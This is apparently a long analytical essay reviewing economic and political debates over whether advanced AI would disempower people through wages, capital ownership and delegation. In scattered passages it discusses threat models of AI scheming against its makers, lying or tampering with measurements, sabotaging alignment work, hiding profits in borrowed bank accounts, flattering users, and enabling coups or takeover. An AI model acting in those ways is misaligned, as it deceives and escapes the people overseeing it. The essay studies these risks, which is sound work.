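Suppose $1 of compute can replace an hour of human writing and $10 of compute can replace an hour of human care, with equally good results. Then no publisher will pay a person more than $1 an hour to write, and no care home will pay more than $10 an hour for care. So people specialise in care and earn at most $10 an hour. Each hour they work frees enough compute to replace ten hours of human writing.

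If the price of compute then halves every year, the most a carer can earn falls to $5 an hour after one year, $2.50 after two and about $0.31 after five, a total fall of 97%. An hour of machine writing costs about $0.03 by then, so care still pays ten times as much as writing and people have the same comparative advantage as before.

Tabarrok's critics made this point. One commenter wrote that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough to eat, and Tabarrok more or less concedes this. Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) argues that comparative advantage is compatible with mass displacement and with owners getting most of the gains.

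How bad a wage of $0.31 an hour would be depends on what it buys. An hour's pay would still buy ten hours of machine writing, as $10 did at the start. The carer would be no worse off if everything she needed became cheaper at the same rate, but there is no particular reason to expect her rent to fall with the price of computer chips.

Several things could keep the price of compute up:

- Chips are hard to make. Smith cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't risen like that, so he infers that the obstacles are specific to making compute.
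- Governments could limit the land and energy that data centres use.
- Demand could outrun supply. Patel noted that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips were available, because smarter models had made each chip more useful.

Trammell describes the historical pattern more gloomily, saying that the value of a computation has halved every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it so quickly. AI may have ended that pattern, but a few years of high chip rents aren't enough to show that it has ended permanently.

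The carer's wage could fall even if the price of compute doesn't. Her maximum hourly wage is the price of compute multiplied by the amount needed to replace an hour of her work. If the price doubles but better software does the same work with a quarter of the compute, her maximum wage falls by half.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where this leads in the long run, assuming that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. People might still do a lot of work under these assumptions, because work that can be automated isn't always worth automating.

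He then divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the rest of the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. He suggests that this type includes the arts, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

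AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose only people repaired power lines. The rest of the economy would grow with the supply of compute, but the number of repairs would be limited to what people could do. The price of a repair would rise until using AI was worthwhile, however much compute that took. This is why Restrepo rejects the idea that people and AI would each keep to their own part of the economy.

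After that, human work and compute are added rather than multiplied. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output equals A × (Q + H), where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of compute. H stays about the same while Q keeps growing, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute.

A worker is then paid the value of the compute she saves. Someone doing supplementary work that nobody has automated earns less, because at a higher wage it would be worth automating her job. So hospitality might provide steady work for a very long time, but its wages can't grow with the economy.

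Wages can persist while labour's share of income disappears. In a made-up example, one unit of compute produces one unit of output, and everyone's work together is worth 100 units of compute.

| Supply of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Workers can buy as much in the last row of this table as in the first, but by the last row nearly everything the economy produces belongs to someone else. Restrepo's own figures are more extreme. He cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. With eight billion people, the labour share would be less than one part in 10^26.

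The carer's wage kept falling because the compute needed to replace her kept getting cheaper. In Restrepo's model, once compute can do all the bottleneck work, each extra unit of it adds the same amount of output. The price of compute, measured in goods, therefore settles at a constant, A, and her wage stops falling.

He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they could earn their old wages there. If they earned less outside, the economy could increase its output by setting up such zones, and a perfectly competitive economy would already have done so. So workers must be earning at least their old wages outside.

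In the model, the old economy uses only human work, but a real AI-free zone would also need fields, buildings and electricity, and it would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents combined would still rise. However, that rise could come from rents alone, so people who don't own land might not benefit.

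The result also applies to total wages, not to each person's. If compute limits automation, people move gradually from one task to another, but if software is the limit, wages can change suddenly, with a pay cut for workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable. Smith describes a similar result in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where wages fall sharply, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

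### Scarce land and energy

Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, focuses on those scarce inputs. It treats AGI as an enormous addition to the workforce and uses the standard Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output is A × L^a × K^b × W^c. L is labour, K is capital such as machinery and buildings, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to one. The wage is what one more worker adds to output.

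Suppose, using invented numbers, that the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 37%. The remaining loss comes from land staying fixed, and technology would have to raise productivity by about 58% to offset it.

Barnett thinks technology could well do that for many years. He fears that, in the near term, developers could add AI workers much faster than anyone could build railways and factories for them to use. In the long term, he argues, innovation has to run into physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI workers to a fixed amount of land and energy pushes wages down.

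In an economy made up only of people, wages can't stay below the cost of survival for long, because workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. AI removes that floor because wages can then fall as low as the cost of running an AI system, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

He puts the chance of human wages crashing below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are guesses, because he can't derive a date from the physical limits, which he believes are still far away. The estimates are also about wages, not welfare. People could live on investments, government support or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they would, though he doesn't rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

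Tabarrok (2025) replies in *What About The Horses?* by challenging the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. If it were, an AI that did the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. People with and without degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other, so he doubts that people and AI would be. By contrast, engines were about equally superior to horses at everything horses did. Horses also couldn't drive tractors, and they didn't own the engines or decide how to spend the proceeds.

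I think this works better against Barnett's simple formula than against his conclusion.

 

In Restrepo's model, AI is also much better at some tasks than at others, so it isn't a perfect substitute in Tabarrok's sense, but the cost of compute still caps every wage. Tabarrok accepts that his case isn't a mathematical deduction. He says it would be in doubt if AI's intelligence stagnated while robotics advanced greatly, or if people spent most of their lives and money in virtual worlds full of AI-made status goods.

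Smith agrees that competition for energy is the real danger, and that markets have sometimes diverted vital resources from local people to rich buyers far away, as when farming for export worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. But he expects most governments to step in before people starve, and in his repost he calls for laws to stop data centres taking too much land and energy. *Don't write off human labor yet* describes a bleaker result from Korinek, in which AI systems that buy things for themselves crowd people out entirely unless something like property rights in a "human reservation" protects them. In both cases, people's wages depend on somebody enforcing a limit on AI, so those wages can't be the source of people's power to enforce it.

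### Demand for people as such

All of this assumes that enough compute can make up for the absence of a person. Restrepo defends the assumption by imagining an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts many people would insist on a human instead.

Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the think tank EIG, thinks people would often choose human service even when a machine could provide it. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026), he points to jobs that machines could have taken over long ago. The player piano dates from 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. Tablets that take orders and payments reached Chili's restaurants in 2013, and the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Expensive restaurants are the least likely to use the tablets, which suggests people want more human service as they get richer.

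Ozimek's examples are less reassuring when adjusted for population. A reader pointed out that the number of American musicians had grown about two and a half times since 1900 while the population had grown more than four and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person as in 1900. Ozimek also acknowledges that sound films put cinema musicians out of work and that factories make nearly all furniture. He suggests wage subsidies if the remaining jobs pay too little.

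Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives a more developed theory in *What will be scarce?* (2026). He starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He expects AI to make most goods cheap too, and spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. He includes nurses, teachers and therapists as well as artists. A doctor could also count if AI did all the paperwork and diagnosis but patients were willing to pay more to hear the result from her.

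Part of his evidence comes from experiments. In one, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random group of others wouldn't be able to buy it. In another, people bid on art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but an AI-made print by only 21%. The second result supports the idea that people see AI products as endlessly reproducible, but neither experiment shows that people would pay enough for human nurses to keep millions of them in work.

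But a preference for human workers raises the maximum wage. If patients will pay $5 an hour extra for a human carer, her maximum wage starts at $15 instead of $10. After five years of falling compute prices it is $5.31 instead of $0.31, because the extra $5 doesn't depend on the price of compute. If some patients refuse machine care however cheap it is, the price of compute doesn't limit what she can charge them.

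It is harder to say how much of the economy this could support. On Patel's podcast, Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 predicting that as people got richer, they would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed tiny. Rich people today buy more human services than poor people do, but in his comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that this is little evidence of what people will buy when there are products nobody has thought of yet.

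Patel had a related worry that money would leave the human economy and not come back, because people buy things from machines but machines don't buy coffee from baristas. The very rich also reinvest most of their wealth. If owners consume half of their income and spend a fifth of that on human services, only 10% of their income reaches workers.

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and claims only that it won't shrink to zero. He also says economists lack the data to predict much, because nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human in most jobs.

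### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Rapid progress in the laboratory speeds up only the first. Factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it made much difference to productivity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it.

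They give similar examples from AI. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption has grown a great deal since then.

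Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over tasks, more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when most work was manual and machines took over much of it, leaving people to run and monitor the machines. In a presentation, Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. His example is radiologists, who remain employed even though their jobs don't seem to depend on outperforming AI at anything.

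Narayanan and Kapoor favour controlling AI through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, rather than having people approve every decision. They agree with the pessimists that a company requiring such approval would either end up rubber-stamping or lose to a less careful rival, which is what happened to the freight company and its 40 dispatchers. The freight company might instead keep four dispatchers to check samples of the AI's plans, cap the prices it can offer and stop it if something looks wrong. That would cost $240,000 a year instead of $2.4 million, or 0.3% of revenue instead of 3%. Competition would be much less likely to eliminate this kind of oversight, but the other 36 dispatchers would still need other work.

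Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. The argument is most convincing where mistakes are visible and the company pays for them. Where the harm falls on others, they rely on regulation, and their analysis excludes military AI.

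This view depends largely on whether people using AI tools can keep up with AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), from the forecasting site Metaculus, reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. The prediction has held so far, but the professionals' lead has fallen from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to almost none.

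Imas calls monitoring AI a transitional role and thinks the jobs that last will be those where the person is what customers are paying for. Patel and Trammell share Wiblin's worry that people would slow down processes built for machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and that they don't know what comes after it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. A reader could therefore accept both their account of the next few decades and Restrepo's account of what follows.

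### Whether a job would give people any power

Pessimists mainly worry that institutions would no longer need people, and having a job doesn't always mean being needed. Restrepo ends his paper by arguing that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI world "we would not be missed." In the last row of the table above, a general strike would reduce output by 0.1%.

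Human services are a slightly different case, because customers would miss them. A strike by nurses would upset patients who wanted a human nurse, including rich and powerful ones, but power stations, tax offices and data centres would keep running. A secure job can also leave a worker without influence, as with a butler whose employer would never replace him with a machine but gives him no say in investments.

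The four remaining dispatchers would have more leverage than thousands of butlers, as long as they understood what the AI was doing and could actually stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor's version is therefore the most direct answer to the pessimists, but it also depends most on people keeping up with AI. It leaves open how many people would have such jobs and whom they would answer to, so power could still rest with a few thousand overseers rather than with everyone.

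Wages have another political use that doesn't depend on strikes. On Patel's podcast, Imas worried that if people lived entirely on a government cheque, whoever was in power could stop it. Someone with her own income can move away, pay a lawyer or support an opposition party without asking an official for money. Even a modest wage would give her some of that independence, though less if her job existed only because of a government subsidy or a legal limit on data centres.

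If wages stay well above subsistence, people could avoid absolute disempowerment without relying on anyone's generosity, but they could still be disempowered in relative terms. In Restrepo's model, workers can be better paid than today and still receive almost none of the economy's income. Any influence they had over the rest of that income would have to come from votes, laws or ownership.

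## The view that owners and officials stay in charge and the danger is rule by a few

If AI did all the work, somebody would still own the computers, companies and land, and there would still be presidents, ministers and judges. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson starts his critique of the pessimists with these owners and officials. He accepts that most of humanity could lose its influence, but he doesn't see how this group would lose theirs while AI does what they want.

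### Where the money goes when wages end

If wages disappear, owners get all of the national income. In the earlier example, the workers' 55 units out of 100 would also go to owners, and since the owners are people, humanity's combined income wouldn't fall. Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues overlook this when they reason from people losing their wages to people losing their economic influence.

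Davidson's argument assumes that AI systems earn nothing for themselves. If they did earn wages, he expects those wages would fall very low. Developers can make copies quickly, and the copies would compete for the same jobs until their pay barely covered the compute they ran on. Thomas Malthus similarly expected human populations to grow until people could only just feed themselves. An AI system that earns $1 an hour and spends $0.99 of it on compute can save only a cent, and the rest goes to its suppliers, including whoever owns the chips. If AI wages stayed high, Davidson says, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

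Commenters questioned both points. Despite competition, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. AI systems might do the same. Taxing AI systems could be as hard as taxing corporations, because it might be unclear which of a system's expenses were investments and which were its own consumption. Davidson conceded that AI pay probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, though he thinks it might get close.

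AI would also need some way to acquire property in the first place. Mowshowitz expects owners who let their AI act freely to beat owners who insist on approving its decisions. Davidson can accept that, because competition may push an owner to stop supervising her AI without giving her any reason to sign away the profits it makes. Davidson suggests that people who grow attached to AI systems might instead give them property out of sympathy.

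### How fast a small share could grow

Suppose people own 95% of the world's wealth and AI systems control the other 5% for their own purposes, so people have 19 times as much. If AI-controlled wealth grows faster than people's by g a year, the ratio of people's wealth to AI-controlled wealth after t years is 19/e^(gt). The shares become equal after ln(19)/g years, or about 2.94/g.

| Gap in yearly growth | Years until people own 50% | Years until people own 5% |
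| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 294 | 589 |
| 2 points | 147 | 294 |
| 5 points | 59 | 118 |
| 10 points | 29 | 59 |

AI's starting share of wealth matters less than one might expect. If its wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, AI will hold half of all wealth after 29 years if it starts with 5%, and after 69 years if it starts with 0.1%. But its growth rate is irrelevant if it starts with nothing and never acquires anything, so a lot depends on whether AI can hold property at all.

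People don't have to get poorer for this to happen. If their wealth grows by 10% a year and AI's by 20%, people are 19 times richer by the time the shares become equal.

AI systems' wealth could grow faster than people's, and one likely cause is that people spend money on themselves. Suppose all wealth earns 15% a year, and people spend a third of their returns on houses, food and holidays while AI systems reinvest everything. People's wealth then grows by 10% a year and AI systems' by 15%. AI systems might also find better investments or pay less tax.

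Each of these has a possible remedy. Davidson expects people to have AI advisers that invest as well as any independent AI, which would remove the difference in returns. In the example, a tax of one third on AI's returns would close the gap even if the government wasted the revenue, and paying it out to people would put them ahead.

Davidson also suggests that governments use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the interest each year. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. But if the return is 10% and someone spends all her interest while other owners reinvest theirs, their capital grows by 10% a year and hers doesn't grow. The scheme would protect her from poverty much better than it would protect her share of influence, whether the other owners are machines or billionaires.

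### Why owning capital might not be enough

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people would lose their share even if they started out owning all the capital and everything stayed peaceful. Like Duvenaud, he compares them to the landed aristocracy, which had at most a minor role within 100 to 200 years, even though it could afford the large investments the new industries needed.

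Part of his explanation is that capital changed form. Farmland gave a steady and fairly predictable return, while factories were riskier but could earn far more and expand much faster. The valuable assets may likewise shift from the companies and buildings people own today to AI systems, compute or something nobody has thought of yet.

An investor could try to avoid this problem by buying a little of everything. Millidge replies that index funds track existing companies, while most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new ones. Even now, nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. The fastest-growing companies also often need little outside money, so their founders keep a larger stake.

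Davidson thinks AI advisers could do this investing, as venture capitalists do today. A commenter defending the paper pointed out that good advice wouldn't have helped most Americans and Canadians invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because they had no legal way to. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, but a company that lists late has usually done much of its growing already. Another commenter noted that the same rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly. If so, the people with access would win, which is closer to Davidson's conclusion than to Millidge's.

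Millidge's more original argument is that owners don't capture all the new value created with their property. A landlord who knows that a field yields 100 sacks of grain, and that the tenant needs 60 to live, can charge 40 in rent and leave the tenant with nothing to save. If someone wants to build a factory on the field, the landlord doesn't know what it will earn, so he is likely to charge too little and the builder keeps the difference. Independent AI systems could likewise keep some of the value they create with human investors' capital, then reinvest it. If the original owners fail to capture even 1% of value in each economic "generation", their share keeps shrinking. Millidge thinks the real loss is much larger, since incumbents probably capture less than half of new value.

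How fast people's share falls depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy doubles in each generation and 1% of the new value from human capital goes to AI. Only half of the doubled economy is new, so people's share falls by about 0.5% each time. The share then takes 138 doublings to halve, by which point the economy is more than 10^41 times its original size. If the leak is 50%, people's share halves in fewer than three doublings.

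Value can also flow from AI back to people. If 1% leaks to AI in each doubling, but taxes and human investors capture 10% of the new value from AI's capital, people's share settles at about 91%. Millidge's claim that keeping ownership is "essentially mathematically impossible" unless the original owners capture everything is true only if nothing comes back to them.

He concedes a lot to Davidson. He sees little economic incentive to build AI that pursues its own long-term goals rather than follows orders. Without independent AI, he thinks, the value would leak to other people. He expects independent systems to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. He also thinks people's political power on Earth would last longer than their economic power, and that almost everyone might live far better than today.

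The aristocracy may not be a good model for a whole species either. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that aristocrats were individuals, with no single interest in keeping their class in power. Many gained from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists, even as industrialization ruined their class. Individual owners could likewise make deals with AI that benefit them but leave humanity as a whole with less.

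In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, one of the paper's authors described how owners might lose out even if everyone respected their property. The author imagines monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a human city. Some humans work loyally for the monkeys, but they are worse at making money than humans who work for themselves. Companies keep bidding for the land and the government keeps taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The story depends on the monkeys' helpers being worse at business than everyone else. Davidson also notes that almost none of the human economy serves monkeys, whereas an economy with human owners would still produce what those owners wanted.

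### Whether formal power stays real

Millidge expects owners to lose practical control before they lose their property. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and those with hundreds of investments have little reason to study any one of them. Shareholders can prevent little beyond the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and better informed, and would work in industries their investors didn't understand.

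A reply to Davidson illustrates this with Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from offices that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what happens to the money. AI-run institutions might similarly collect income in the name of human owners who have little say over it.

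Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was executed. Later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to earlier kings. If AI followed this pattern, it would overthrow some governments by force and the rest would then surrender, which would be an AI takeover.

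Davidson asks how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control. If alignment worked, they would have truthful AI that could warn them. They would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they expect to meet again, each can punish the other for cheating, so cooperation can last. As a last resort, he suggests, leaders could wait in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then come out to take control of the resources.

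Owners and officials might not be at much of a disadvantage if they stay in charge. In a related discussion, one participant compares two AI companies in a race that only one can win. The first wants only its AI systems to have power, and the second wants its human owners to keep control. If alignment is solved, the second company's AI can compete just as hard and let the owners decide afterwards how to use what it wins. The only extra thing it has to do is keep them alive, so it has almost a 50% chance of winning.

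If alignment isn't solved, the second company has to slow down. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it stops for one month to work on safety. Its chance of finishing first falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the safety work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the company has a 1/6 chance of winning with its owners in control. This assumes it pauses only once, though. If it had to pause again for every new generation of AI, it would keep falling further behind.

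The paper's defenders don't think a few dozen people control large states and companies even now. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution and may have to do what it needs. So it matters whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up only approving its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

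Other replies concern the leaders' choices. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. They might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and each leader who did so would pressure the others to do the same. Even if they all wanted to cooperate, they might not agree on how to divide the benefits.

### Three conditions that would block total disempowerment

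A critic who responded to the paper when it appeared online argued that humanity as a whole would probably keep control if three conditions held:

- AI doesn't lie egregiously or tamper with measurements when its makers try to prevent this.
- AI systems don't get strong property rights before people are fairly confident that they are aligned.
- No global war breaks out that seems worth risking humanity's destruction.

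If AI is honest, owners and politicians can find out what their systems are doing. If AI can't own property, its profits still belong to people, who can redirect the AI. A government that isn't fighting a desperate war can survive without accepting whatever its AI does. The critic wasn't certain about any of this, and put the chance that human-level AI would secretly scheme against its makers at perhaps 20%. Even without scheming, there was perhaps a 10% chance that it would lie egregiously despite some effort to stop it. Together these estimates give a 28% chance that AI would not be honest.

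One of the paper's authors, speaking only for themselves, replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions failing completely. Companies can manipulate people without lying outright, and the threat of war can distort a government's priorities even if no war happens. The author agreed that AI probably wouldn't get strong legal rights, but expected it to gain similar power in practice, because competition would push people to let it make decisions they couldn't properly oversee. Another commenter added that an AI system wouldn't need legal rights if it could find a person willing to lend it a bank account and a legal identity.

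The critic wasn't persuaded that this would leave everyone powerless, because shareholders would still get the profits and could spend them on art or on filling the world with happy lizards. The critic asked how shareholders would lose that purchasing power, and why a politician wouldn't win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the government built gold statues of AI gods.

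The author's reply explains how companies and governments could start to harm people without anyone choosing it, but not how human owners would all lose the profits. AI systems might keep the profits in borrowed bank accounts, if they controlled enough accounts and their human partners had reasons not to take the money. The critic also admitted that if any of the conditions failed, especially the first, the feedback between institutions that the paper describes would make that condition hard to restore.

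### Davidson's own attempt to disempower everyone

Davidson tried to write the missing story himself. His version has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, so hundreds of people would have to coordinate. The AI doesn't seek power, but it is somewhat misaligned. To compete, people have to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own worthless aims and leave people the rest.

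Culture makes this easier to accept. People come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, or that what happens in 20 years isn't their concern. Most prefer AI that flatters them over AI that tells them they are wasting the future, and they take warnings from the minority as insults. Governments can't make binding deals, because no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to prove that it would keep its promises. People might survive, but they would waste nearly everything they could have achieved.

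Davidson also considers whether this could happen even if alignment were solved. Companies might know how to make truthful AI but stop offering it because its answers embarrassed them, and then start believing their own systems' excuses. He finds both versions more convincing than he expected, but still fairly unlikely. Company employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves, and AI that tells the truth about things people can check might also do so about things they can't.

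He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which would raise the usual worries about takeover.

For these reasons, Davidson estimates that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment is about ten times as likely as universal disempowerment despite solved alignment. If the first had a 20% chance, the second would have about 2%. One of the paper's defenders objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup, and Davidson qualified his summary in response.

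### Inequality among owners

Davidson's argument shows that people would receive the income, but not which people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become extremely unequal after full automation unless something prevents it. The returns from new technology increasingly go to private companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. When they wrote, the sultan of Oman could own part of xAI, but an American saving through a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account, couldn't own any of it directly.

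If machines no longer needed workers, poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. These countries have grown quickly by importing machines and know-how that make their underused workers more productive.

Large fortunes have often broken up because of wars, revolutions or careless heirs. AI could make such breakups rarer by making the world more stable or by giving rich people more control over their money after they die, and some might not die at all. Trammell and Patel think that unless the rich become unusually generous, essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality would be a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it. A tax in just one country would encourage owners to move their investments elsewhere.

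The table above also shows how wealth could concentrate among people. If a few thousand families own 5% of all wealth and their share grows from returns 10 percentage points a year higher than everyone else's, they own half after 29 years and 95% after 59.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes the blog No Set Gauge's comparatively pleasant version of this future, "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". AI takes the place of Norway's oil, and everyone lives well on the proceeds. But people without much capital have no chance of affecting anything beyond their own social circle, and even people with capital might have none. Most citizens are relatively disempowered without suffering any absolute loss.

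### Two routes to rule by a few

The Norwegian version depends on somebody sharing the money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) use the term "intelligence curse" for what could happen if powerful people have no reason to share it. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with a lot of oil or minerals to neglect their people because the government can fund itself from exports. The mechanism is the same one the pessimists describe for states, except that the people at the top keep their power. They could neglect everyone else without planning to or breaking the law, just by following their incentives and gradually spending less on schools, clinics and roads.

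An AI-enabled coup is deliberate and relies on obedient machines in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues (2025) consider the danger greater if AI systems obey one leader above the law, if someone has secretly made them loyal to a particular person, or if only a small group can use the most capable ones. Davidson worries more about coups than about the intelligence curse because he expects a coup to leave power in even fewer hands. The intelligence curse could make a coup easier by leaving the public poorer and less organised.

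### Good odds for humanity, bad odds for most people

On this view, there is reason for optimism about humanity because some people could still decide what AI did. They could change their minds, correct mistakes or share what they had. Sharing would probably be cheap. In one discussion of the paper, a participant put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. Another replied that food alone is a very low bar, and that giving people today's living standards would take roughly all of today's output. If the economy grew a hundredfold, the same amount would be only 1% of output.

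This view is pessimistic about most people because they couldn't insist on getting even that 1%. In a world without wages, everyone who isn't a large owner would be like a pensioner who may starve if she loses her pension, because she can't earn more as a worker could. They would rely on governments to protect their payments and on owners not to want the money for something else. One reply to Davidson suggests that a future oligarch might rather spend it on simulating humanity's greatest achievements than on keeping ordinary people alive.

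A commenter under Mowshowitz's post took the distinction between humanity and most humans to its extreme by imagining a billionaire who takes over the Earth, kills almost everyone who disagrees with him, and lives a very rich life with AI that still obeys him. The commenter argued that this wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled. Another commenter found the idea disgusting and thought such a life would terribly impoverish human values. Davidson doesn't assume that human rulers are best, since he thinks well-aligned AI could make many decisions better than selfish and closed-minded people do.

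## The view that handing decisions to trustworthy AI is no loss

If well-aligned AI would make better decisions than people do, it may not matter much that people stop making them. A patient under anaesthetic can't overrule her surgeon, but she chose the operation, and if it goes well she can do more afterwards than before. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson objects that pessimists seem to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He thinks handing them to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and that refusing to do so could be "a grave mistake".

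When Duvenaud compared human control to letting a child perform surgery, he was predicting how people will come to see it. Davidson makes a similar comparison, to a 10-year-old making big decisions, and he thinks people who see it that way will be right. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted.

### When a delegate adds to control

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post compares a corrigible AI to prosthetic legs and an independent AI to servants carrying a sedan chair. Both can get you across town, but you do the walking yourself only with the prosthetic legs.

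*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reviews economic theories of delegation. Delegating is worthwhile when the delegate knows more than you do and has nearly the same goals. Suppose a mayor deciding how much to spend on flood defences would miss the right amount by $10 million on her own. An AI can work out the right amount, but its training has biased it towards construction, so it always recommends $3 million too much. The mayor does better by following its advice. If the bias were $15 million, she would do better to trust her own guess.

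Suppose the city becomes harder to understand, perhaps because AI systems run most of its economy, and the mayor's own error grows to $20 million. She should now delegate even to the AI with the $15 million bias, but the city will still end up further from what its residents want than it was when she decided for herself. Davidson's case is strong when the AI's bias is small, but a large bias favors the pessimists.

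The mayor also has to find out how large the bias is. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI that picks the options and describes the trade-offs can have real authority even if the mayor still signs every decision. Kolt (2026) applies the law of agency to AI and doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at enormous speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

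The scenario AI 2040 includes a handover to AI. Davidson supports a handover only if there is strong evidence of deep alignment. Until people have that evidence, he would want even a company run entirely by AI to have a human owner.

### An AI representative for everyone

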